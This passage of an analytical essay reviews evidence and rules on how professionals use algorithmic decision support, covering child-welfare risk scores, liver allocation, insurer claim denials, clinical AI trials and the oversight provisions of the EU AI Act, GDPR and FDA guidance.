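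The screeners may not have noticed anything wrong with the tool. They could still see the correct records, and a screener who read the file and gave the score little weight would have produced the same pattern. The comparison may also be flawed, because some scores changed on recalculation when the county had learned more about the family since the call, such as who the alleged abuser was. If it learned this by investigating, the original scores of investigated referrals would be more likely to look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

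Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated more than half of the referrals that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, and they showed no clear tendency to discount inflated scores below the top range. Because the study treats the recalculated score as correct, it shows how screeners coped with a computing fault, but not whether they were right to override a properly calculated score.

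De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners coped partly because they had learned the job before the county introduced the tool. They ask whether people hired later would do as well, which is a version of the never-skilling question.

### Race and discretion

Discretion can also change who bears the burden of investigation. A 2022 study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared what Allegheny screeners did with what would have happened if the county had simply followed the tool. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The last row below comes from their counts.

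| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| A rule to investigate every child labelled high risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| A rule to investigate only children labelled "mandatory" | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

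Stapleton and colleagues conclude that screeners reduced the tool's racial disparity by 10.8 points. That figure compares the screeners' decisions with a rule the county never used, which would have investigated 58% of children, more than the screeners did. But investigating more children doesn't fully explain the rule's wider disparity, because a rule limited to the "mandatory" label would have investigated only 26% of children and still produced a wider disparity than the screeners did. Compared with the period before the tool, however, the disparity hardly changed.

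A smaller gap in investigation rates does not prove better judgement, because we cannot tell from the rates alone why they differed. If Black children in the county faced more danger on average, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected. If past investigations had fallen too heavily on Black families, a tool that relied on those records would overstate the danger to Black children.

Accuracy does not settle the matter either. Measured against the tool's own targets, the tool's decisions were right for 51.0% of children and the screeners' for 46.5% in the original analysis. The corrected data put the tool at 48.4% and the screeners at 50.4%. The researchers no longer say which was more accurate, and they compare grading screeners on these targets to grading players at "a game they are not actually playing".

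Both studies examined the first version of the tool, which Allegheny County used until November 2018, according to its *Methodology V2* report (2019). The county has since changed the model and its policies. In October 2026, it said it was still using the tool to support professional judgement.

### A trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills looked at what happened to the children instead of grading workers on the outcome the tool predicted. In the Colorado county they studied, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, whether the team could see a household's risk score was random. Like Allegheny's score, it predicted removal from home. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation.

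The researchers then traced 4,681 children in statewide hospital records. They built an index of harm from six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, including visits for injuries and exposure to drugs.

| Measure | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury visits per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
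| Urgent visits per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Children with the worst 1% of index values | 1.5% | −0.9 percentage points | 0.004 |

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Visits of all six kinds fell, but none of the declines was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1%. They found no significant change in later reports or in removals, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

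The effect on decisions is harder to see. Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score. More surprisingly, seeing a high score did not make them more likely to investigate. Measured by reliance, the tool would seem to have made no difference.

Grimon and Mills argue that the score changed which families the teams chose in other ways. Among children whose reports the teams dismissed, later harm was lower when the team had seen the score, though only marginally significantly. Among children the teams chose to investigate, injuries were found in about 11% with the score and 6% without it. When teams saw the score, their notes were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039). The reduction in harm came almost entirely from referrals where the notes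 expressed uncertainty.

One explanation is that the score gave the team a quick summary of the family's past, leaving more time to ask what had changed. A team might see a high score, recognise that it reflected old problems, and turn to the new boyfriend the caller had mentioned. But word counts cannot show that anyone reasoned this way, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number would have prompted workers to think about family history.

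Transcripts from Douglas County, another Colorado county where workers used a similar tool, are less encouraging. Wildeman's team recorded discussions of 207 reports there and found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions. Workers questioned scores that conflicted with their own judgement but never scores that supported it.

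The timing of the advice may explain some of the difference. Douglas County told its teams to look at the score after reaching an initial assessment. In Grimon and Mills's county, a team member looked it up after someone read out the allegation but before the team deliberated. A score can direct people's attention if they see it early, but later it mostly gives them something to agree or disagree with. Neither study tested this, but an agency could by randomly varying when its teams see the score.

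In a third setting, workers did follow the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. So we cannot tell whether a tool has helped children from whether workers' reliance on it changed.

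### Judging critical use

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to assess professionals when their task has no agreed right answer. It defines critical use as the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. A screener may be using the tool critically whether they accept a low score because the call raises no new concern or reject it because a teacher has just described a fresh bruise. The evaluator looks at how the screener related the score to the other evidence, not whether they followed the score.

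To test whether people could learn this, the researchers ran a randomised online experiment in which novices practised screening child-maltreatment reports with an AI's predictions. Afterwards, the novices disagreed with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they had drawn on the story in each report, which the model could not use.

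The weakness of using experienced workers as the standard is that novices who come to resemble them may also copy their mistakes. The Allegheny screeners' response to the faulty scores suggests that experienced workers' disagreement with a tool can be informative. But the workers in Douglas County expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool did not use those records, and they did not question scores that matched their own views. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm they were overriding.

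Extra context does not always help with prediction either. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) used records from 277 families at an agency in the American Midwest to train models to predict whether children would return to their parents. The most accurate model based on standard risk questionnaires identified only 16.7% of the children who did not return, and the most accurate one based on topics in caseworkers' notes identified 35.7%. The notes contained details that the questionnaires missed, but they also reflected the writer's point of view. A person reading the full notes might do better than a model given only their topics, but an evaluator should test this.

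Evaluators could check for copied errors by writing cases in which experienced workers' usual reason for rejecting a score is wrong. In Douglas County, workers dismissed one report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. A test case could keep the old history and high score but add a caller who says the same injury happened again this week. A trainee who has learned only that old history inflates scores will dismiss the report, while one who compares the history with the call should see that the problem has returned. Experienced workers should take the test too, because the evaluator needs to know whether trainees should imitate them.

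### A score that chooses the patient

People can use decision support critically only if they have a real choice, and the UK's system for offering livers now leaves doctors with less choice. Before 2018, a transplant centre that received an offer usually decided which of its patients would get the liver. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant introduced a national scheme in which software ranks many patients with chronic liver disease across the country by a Transplant Benefit Score and offers the liver to a named patient. The surgeon can decline the offer for that patient, but cannot give the liver to someone else on the centre's list.

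The score is an estimate of how much longer the patient would live over the next five years with this liver than without a transplant:

benefit = expected years alive with the transplant − expected years alive without it

Each term has a maximum of five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 4.6 of the next five years with a transplant and 2.6 without it, a benefit of 2.0 years. A 62-year-old would live for 4.2 years with it and 1.7 without it, a benefit of 2.5 years. The 62-year-old ranks first, even if the 30-year-old could expect to gain several decades after the fifth year.

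This suits allocation better than a simple risk score because it estimates what the transplant would add. It also makes two centres treat the same patient the same way. But whoever chose the five-year limit decided how much later years should count, and a surgeon who disagrees cannot correct that for individual patients. Judging the surgeon's reasoning would therefore miss most of the judgement in the system. An evaluator would have to examine why the formula was chosen, who took part in choosing it, and whether they considered younger patients.

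### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Insurance provides the opposite case, in which professionals formally keep their discretion but might not use it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software identified claims in which a test did not match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Cigna said the system helped it pay for routine tests faster and that the reviews took place after patients received care.

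At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Some may have been correct under the patients' insurance plans, but that speed is strong evidence that doctors were not reading individual files. We can see this without knowing the right answer in any of the cases.

Longer times are much less informative. The teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, but they settled some clear cases quickly, the fastest in about a minute. An evaluator could estimate the least time someone would need to open and read the essential documents, then investigate decisions that took less.

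Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed in March 2025. A month earlier, a judge in Minnesota had allowed some claims to proceed in a suit accusing UnitedHealth of using a predictive tool to cut short older patients' care. Neither ruling decided whether the accusations were true.

### What is a family owed?

People object to a very fast denial partly because it may be wrong. But many would object even if it were right, because nobody had considered the patient's case. The same objection arises in child protection. According to the Pulitzer Center, families in Allegheny County and their lawyers are not allowed to know the tool's scores. KTVZ reported that the Hackneys, a couple trying to regain custody of their daughter, could not question any score she might have had because officials would not disclose it.

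One argument for giving reasons is that they help people correct mistakes. A parent who knows that the county's records list a drug conviction can point out that the conviction belongs to someone else. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group criticised the Allegheny tool in an analysis because it had no mechanism to amend past data and used behavioural health records, which often reveal disabilities. The Associated Press reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool after US Justice Department lawyers urged them to describe how it might reinforce bias against disabled people (WESA, 2023).

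Suppose a tool never makes mistakes, so reasons aren't needed to correct them. It identifies two families whose children need protection. Officials tell the first mother that children in families with records like hers often end up in foster care. They tell the second that her son has come to school hungry for three weeks, and ask her why. Both investigations are justified, but only the second mother has heard a reason about her own conduct and had a chance to answer it. On the view that reasons still matter here, an agency that uses its power over people should treat them as able to understand and dispute what it does, even if their answers would not change the result.

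Defenders of fixed rules reply that when cases are considered individually, the result often depends on who considers them. In Grimon and Mills's trial, among children with below-median risk, teams that could not see a score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams that could see the score investigated both groups at similar rates. Some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the true gap may have been much smaller. Still, treating similar people alike is part of a fair procedure, and a family could reasonably prefer a consistent formula to a discussion that treats Black children this way.

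This is a good argument against leaving discretion unchecked, but it does not justify denying families reasons for decisions. A county can use a score to make its decisions more consistent, tell families how it used the score, and still require an official to respond to what families say. A formula can also treat people inconsistently. For example, it can give two equally safe families different scores because one has used public services more often and so has a longer record.

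The claim to reasons has practical limits. Grimon and Mills note that families whose reports the agency dismisses often never learn that anyone reported them. Telling every family could cause distress or expose the caller. The child also has a claim to careful consideration, and a delay for the parents' benefit may leave the child in danger. In an emergency, the agency may have to act first and explain afterwards. (How much accuracy an agency should give up for a fairer process is a further question, as is what the law requires.)

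### What an evaluator can score

People who disagree about the final decision can often still agree that a reason was false or that someone overlooked an important fact. An evaluator can therefore score parts of a screening decision without knowing whether the county should have investigated.

| What to score | A question for the reviewer | What could mislead the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons | Does the file support them, and do they concern this family? | The worker may have written them after deciding |
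| The facts considered | Did the worker address the main signs of danger and safety? | Longer notes mention more facts |
| Consistency | Would another team reach the same decision? | Teams can share the same mistake |

Reviewers can check a worker's reasons against the case file. If a worker dismisses a high score because the agency has already investigated the problem, the reviewer can look for the investigation and see whether it covered the same concern. If the worker says that the tool gave too much weight to a parent's criminal record, the reviewer can check whether the tool used that record. A reason for departing from a score should also add information that the score does not include. A teacher's report of a bruise could do this, but "This family has no history" is a weak reason for rejecting a low score that already reflects the lack of history.

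To assess which facts a worker considered, reviewers could make a short list of the relevant facts in each test report before seeing the worker's notes. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) observed social workers in Colorado who already weighed risk factors against protective ones, considering, for instance, the child's age and whether a trusted adult was active in the child's life. A worker who records three dangers but ignores the grandmother who lives with the family has missed a protective factor, whatever the decision. To avoid rewarding length, reviewers should credit only facts on the list and ask how each one affected the decision.

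To test consistency, several teams should judge the same reports, because similar rates of investigation can hide disagreement about which families to investigate. Two teams that each investigate 30 out of 100 reports may choose the same 30 families or have none in common. If they chose at random, they would share about nine. Reviewers should then examine the disagreements, since one team may have missed a fact that the other noticed, or both may have understood the facts equally well but placed different weight on family privacy. A team that missed a fact needs training. If the teams weighed privacy differently, managers should state the agency's priorities so that a family's treatment doesn't depend on which team reviews its report.

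Teams that share a prejudice will agree with each other, so some of the test reports should come in matched pairs that differ only in the family's race or neighbourhood. If teams investigate one version more often than the other, the agency has found a fault without having to decide which families deserved an investigation.

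## What do evaluation guidelines and laws ask for?

Planted errors, matched test cases and sessions with the tool off take staff time. Most hospitals and agencies will probably use them only if a journal, funder or regulator insists, and few do now. Under reporting guidelines, researchers who publish studies of clinical AI should describe how clinicians used it, and European law will soon require that someone competent can overrule a high-risk system. But none of the main guidelines or laws requires anyone to measure how well professionals work without the tool.

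### Checklists for clinical studies

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should include when they write up a study. DECIDE-AI, published in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), covers small, early studies in which a tool begins to affect the care of real patients. Many of its 27 items, which 151 experts from 18 countries helped choose, concern the people who use the tool.

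| What researchers should report | What the item leaves open |
|---|---|
| The training users had before the study | Whether the training worked |
| How users reached the final decision, and who made it | Whether they reasoned well |
| How often users agreed with the tool, why they departed from it, and whether it changed their minds | Whether the advice was worth following |
| Significant errors by the tool or its users | What the users would have done alone |
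| Users' learning curves | How well they perform with the tool off |

The item on agreement comes closest to measuring reliance. A research team could satisfy most of it by reporting that doctors agreed with the tool in 85% of cases and listing their reasons for disagreeing in the rest. Like an override rate, that figure does not show whether the advice the doctors rejected was wrong. Changes of mind are more informative because researchers can report them only if they know what the doctor thought before seeing the tool's advice.

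A learning curve plots users' performance against their experience. In a study of a new tool, this normally means performance with the tool, and the curve could rise while the same doctors got worse at working without it. DECIDE-AI also makes a comparison group optional. Vasey and colleagues argue that early studies are often too small to prove a benefit, and that earlier data can show what unassisted care achieves. A study can therefore follow DECIDE-AI in full without measuring unassisted skill.

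DECIDE-AI is a standard for reporting studies, not for running them, so a team that never examined learning curves can satisfy the item on them by saying so and explaining why. Vasey and colleagues left users' trust out of the standard because there was no accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. This omission probably matters little, since trust questionnaires are a poor guide to what people do.

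CONSORT-AI applies to later, randomised trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to the general checklist for trials. Researchers should state what expertise users needed and how the tool's output contributed to decisions. For example, if software gives the probability that a mole is cancerous, the report should explain how doctors interpreted the number and at what probability they would remove the mole. It should also mention any difference between how doctors were supposed to decide and how they actually decided.

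Under another item, researchers should report any analysis of the tool's errors or explain why they did not do one. The item would be much more useful if they also had to report how many of those errors users caught. CONSORT-AI has no item on overrides, learning curves or performance after the tool is removed, which may be one reason so few trials look for changes in users' behaviour. A trial's control group usually shows how colleagues without the tool perform, but not how the tool has affected its users' skill.

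*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, recommends starting now to record how clinicians review, override or act on AI advice, instead of waiting until researchers have established that a model predicts well.

### Another meaning of "process"

The UK's Medical Research Council has published guidance on "process evaluation", but it uses the term differently. In *Process evaluation of complex interventions*, Moore, Audrey and colleagues (2015) explain how to study whether staff delivered an intervention as planned and how it produced its effects. The guidance was written for public health programmes, such as anti-bullying schemes in schools, though Moore and colleagues consider it relevant to health services too. Its main terms would apply to a call-screening tool like this:

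| Term | Meaning | A question about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Whether staff delivered the intervention as intended | Did the screen show the correct score? |
| Dose | How much of it they delivered | For what share of reports did screeners look at the score? |
| Reach | Whether the intended people came into contact with it | Did screeners on every shift use it? |
| Mechanism | How it produced change | Did a high score lead screeners to make more calls? |
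| Context | Outside conditions that helped or hindered it | Were there enough investigators to act on the scores? |

A routine fidelity check might have caught the fault in Allegheny County that showed screeners the wrong scores. It would also record whether teams saw the score before or after forming a view, a difference that may explain why similar tools had different effects in two Colorado counties.

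This guidance is more explicit than the checklists about the need for measurement. Moore and colleagues recommend collecting figures on fidelity, dose and reach, preferably at several points in time, and using interviews to find unexpected effects. They also want evaluators to write down how the intervention is supposed to work and then test that explanation. A health leaflet, for instance, might rest on the assumption that people behave unhealthily because they don't know the risks. A county might introduce a risk score because it believes that screeners overlook a family's history. If that belief is right, screeners who see the score should mention relevant history more often in their notes, and an evaluator can count how often they do. The evaluation then covers screeners' reasoning, but only because the county's theory involves it.

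Where possible, evaluators should analyse this evidence before they know the trial's results. That is a sensible precaution against outcome bias.

Moore and colleagues illustrate the difficulties with a Welsh scheme in which doctors referred patients to exercise classes. The evaluators found serious problems with how staff delivered parts of it. But the government had not fully specified how the scheme was meant to work, and the evaluators were still working this out after the study began, so they had little time to develop good measures of some key activities. A hospital that waits until an AI tool is running to decide what counts as a good override will have the same problem. It may also have lost its only chance to measure what doctors could do before the tool arrived. The guidance does not specifically recommend measuring this baseline.

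### Testing the clinician and the AI together

In *We need a new paradigm to think about generative AI*, an editorial in BMJ Quality & Safety, Rodman and Zwaan (2026) argue that researchers should stop testing language models as if they worked alone, and should test whether clinicians do better with the model than without it. Doctors already benefit from second opinions from colleagues who are sometimes wrong. An AI with a known bias could help in the same way, for example if it accounts for how rare a disease is while the doctor knows what is going round locally.

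Rodman and Zwaan also object to test cases written to lure people or models into a particular error. Such cases show that the error can happen, but not how often it happens on a ward. Experiments that deliberately give participants wrong advice have the same limit.

Comparing clinicians with and without AI is a better guide to patient care than a model's exam score. It is less useful for detecting deskilling, because the AI's benefit will appear to grow if clinicians get worse without it, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy study. Evaluators who make this comparison should therefore keep the original unassisted results and report them alongside the new ones. Combined scores also don't show what the clinician and the AI each contributed. Turchi and colleagues say that tracing each contribution is difficult but essential when someone has to justify the decision.

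### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include many tools that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits and services, and tools that sort emergency patients by urgency. Medical software can also count as high-risk when it is part of a regulated product. Article 14 mainly covers how developers design these systems, and Article 26 sets duties for the organisations that use them.

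Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, a hospital or agency must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The hospital or agency must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

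These duties concern what people are able to do. A hospital could give its doctors training, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and never find out whether the doctors catch any errors. The warning may do little by itself if automation bias is as hard to correct as outcome bias.

The requirement of competence comes closest to protecting unassisted skill. A doctor who can no longer read a scan alone would struggle to judge when the software has misread it, so a regulator could reasonably argue that competence includes this ability. But Article 26 sets no test of competence and no schedule for checking it, so a hospital might try to comply with a training certificate from the year the tool arrived.

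The logs may be the most useful part for evaluators if they show when staff opened a case and whether they followed the advice. But six months is a short time to keep them. A child-protection score may predict events two years ahead, so an agency that deletes its logs after six months will no longer have them when it could compare them with what happened.

The Act also requires public bodies to describe how human oversight will work before they use many high-risk systems. People significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An official who has to give that explanation has some reason to think about the case, though the official could also write it after deciding.

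Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the human oversight duties unchanged, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. For systems built into regulated products, the date is August 2028. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year when the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says they mainly buy time. The delay would be a good time to measure how professionals perform before the rules apply.

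### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, a person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

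Most decision-support tools fall outside Article 22 if a professional really makes the decision. European regulators say in their guidance that this involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant information.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to some scores. It held that a German credit agency itself made an automated decision when it calculated a person's score, if lenders drew "strongly" on that score to decide whether to offer a contract. How much people rely on a score can therefore determine which legal rules apply to it. But a court would need more than the rate of agreement to judge that reliance, because a careful lender will usually agree with an accurate score.

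The UK has since rewritten its version of the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

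The UK Act also now lets organisations automate many significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health records, so a hospital that uses such records has less freedom to automate than a lender that uses only financial data.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has advised that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. This standard is workable because it depends on evidence of what reviewers did. A British insurer whose doctors rejected claims in 1.2 seconds each, as Cigna's reportedly did, would struggle to meet it. A screener who phones the school before following a low score should meet it easily.

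The legal test of meaningful involvement can identify rubber-stamping, but it was not designed to separate good judgement from bad. A screener might read the whole file, misunderstand it and follow a wrong score, and still count as meaningfully involved.

### Independent review in American rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress exempted certain decision-support software in 2016, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in guidance that it revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

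- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently.

The last condition is meant to ensure that professionals do not "rely primarily" on the software. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it works and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show when important patient information is missing. If a tool recommended a blood thinner and listed the facts behind its advice, a doctor could see that the list left out the patient's old stomach bleed.

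The 2026 revision is more lenient in one respect. The FDA previously treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

This test covers what the software allows and what its maker intends. It does not require the maker to show that doctors review the basis, or that they notice mistakes when they do. This matters because, in the dermatology experiment with CORA, physicians could check the passages it cited but were often misled by them. Giving doctors the sources is worthwhile, but someone still has to test whether doctors can use them.

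Software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy does not qualify for the exemption, because it analyses images. Child-protection scores are not medical devices, so the FDA's rules do not apply to them.

### What hospitals did in 2026

Hospitals can measure clinicians' skills without a law requiring it, and several discussed skill loss in 2026. Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked "what are the skills that we need to retain?" Poon said that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is not there.

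Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, was less worried. He had once feared that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, better technology let surgeons treat many of those complications without opening the abdomen. A hospital therefore has to decide which skills it still needs before it can test them sensibly.

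According to Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, Banner Health's president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills, and described how the organisation scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. Reviewing tools beforehand could help prevent never-skilling, but it cannot show whether trainees go on to acquire the skills. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports more generally that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

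None of these organisations appears to have published figures on how well its staff perform without AI. The Polish, Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies reported such figures, but they were research projects, not routine monitoring.

The Becker's Hospital Review article *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care* says formal training often lags behind the introduction of AI tools. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, has issued guidance for hospital leaders and calls for investment in education and for collaboration with specialists in how people use equipment.

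*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal system for clinicians to oversee the tool after its launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live is too strong, because some hospitals may have had oversight that the researchers did not report, though outsiders cannot learn anything from unreported oversight.

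### The instruments compared

In this table, "measure" means that the instrument calls for data, although researchers using DECIDE-AI can instead explain why they have none. "Describe" means that a written account is enough.

| Instrument | Outcome | Reasoning | Use of advice | Unassisted skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Measure | Describe how users decided and why they rejected advice | Measure agreement; describe changes of mind | Not required |
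| CONSORT-AI | Measure | Not required | Describe how the output contributed to decisions | Describe the expertise users needed |
| Medical Research Council guidance | Left to the accompanying outcome study | Measure if the tool is supposed to change it | Measure delivery and users' responses | Not specifically mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Report serious incidents | Not required | Make overrides possible; keep logs | Competence required, but no test |
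| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Not required | Regulators expect the reviewer to consider all relevant information | Decision must not be solely automated, with exceptions | Regulators expect competence, but set no test |
| UK rules after the 2025 Act | Not required | Not specifically mentioned | Human involvement must be meaningful, or safeguards apply | Not specifically mentioned |
| FDA exemption for decision support | Not required by the exemption | Software must let the professional review its basis | Professional should not have to rely primarily on it | Not required |

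## When should better outcomes outweigh a weaker process?

A hospital can follow all of these rules and still not know what to do when patients do better with a tool but their doctors check less carefully or lose skill. Most patients would choose a careless process if it found a cancer that a careful one would miss. Anyone who gives process some weight against outcomes has to explain how doing so benefits patients.

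### Better results with less human work

The strongest evidence for putting results first comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez describes. Researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. They analysed results for 105,934 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
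| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers found between screening rounds, after a mammogram that seemed clear. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was "non-inferior" on this measure, meaning not worse by more than a set margin, and found that it was. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

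The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, each mammogram had about 1.1 human readings on average instead of two. A process measure that counted how many specialists looked at each image would have recorded worse care. But on these figures, a health service that insisted on two human readers would find about 14 fewer cancers at screening for every 10,000 women and use nearly twice as much radiologist time.

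In smaller reading experiments that Sánchez also reviews, accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. The same may have happened in MASAI. But if a cancer was diagnosed between screening rounds because a radiologist trusted the software, the interval-cancer rate already includes it, and an evaluator who also marked the tool down for automation bias would count the same harm twice.

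In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial was not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

In diagnosis, the argument for putting outcomes first is that doctors may add little to a good tool. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a partner. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others gave theirs first, using conventional resources, and then saw the AI's. In both groups, the software also compared the two analyses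 and criticised each diagnosis.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI scored higher than the physicians who used it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, GPT-4 alone outscored doctors in Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

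The trial also found a problem with asking the AI for a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The AI seems to have drawn on the physician's answer, so its agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared.

The gap was much larger for a newer system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36%. Margondai and colleagues had objected that doctors in an earlier version of the study, who averaged 20%, couldn't use search engines. The physicians in the newer version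 could look things up, which partly answers that objection.

However, the physicians were generalists. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, points out that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases, and none took part. The system also scored 80% on more ordinary emergency cases, about 1.7 times the physicians' rate. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

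MAI-DxO reached its diagnoses with fewer tests than the physicians, and at a third to a half of their cost. Efficiency in gathering evidence is a measure of process, so by that measure the software had a better process as well as better results. Defenders of human deliberation cannot assume that good process and good results will conflict, or that the human process is always stronger.

### Skills that medicine has given up

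Patients are not always worse off when clinicians lose a skill. Tanner reports Nabil Chehade's example of open abdominal surgery, which surgeons needed less often as technology improved. A hospital that had tested its surgeons on that technique every year might have used their time poorly.

Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, make a similar argument by analogy with calculators, which they say freed mathematicians to work on harder problems. They expect doctors to move towards complex procedures, communication and overseeing AI as software takes over routine work. They also cite a study in which trainee radiologists made fewer errors in scoring lung disease when they used AI. That result doesn't show that the trainees had learned to score the disease as accurately without AI.

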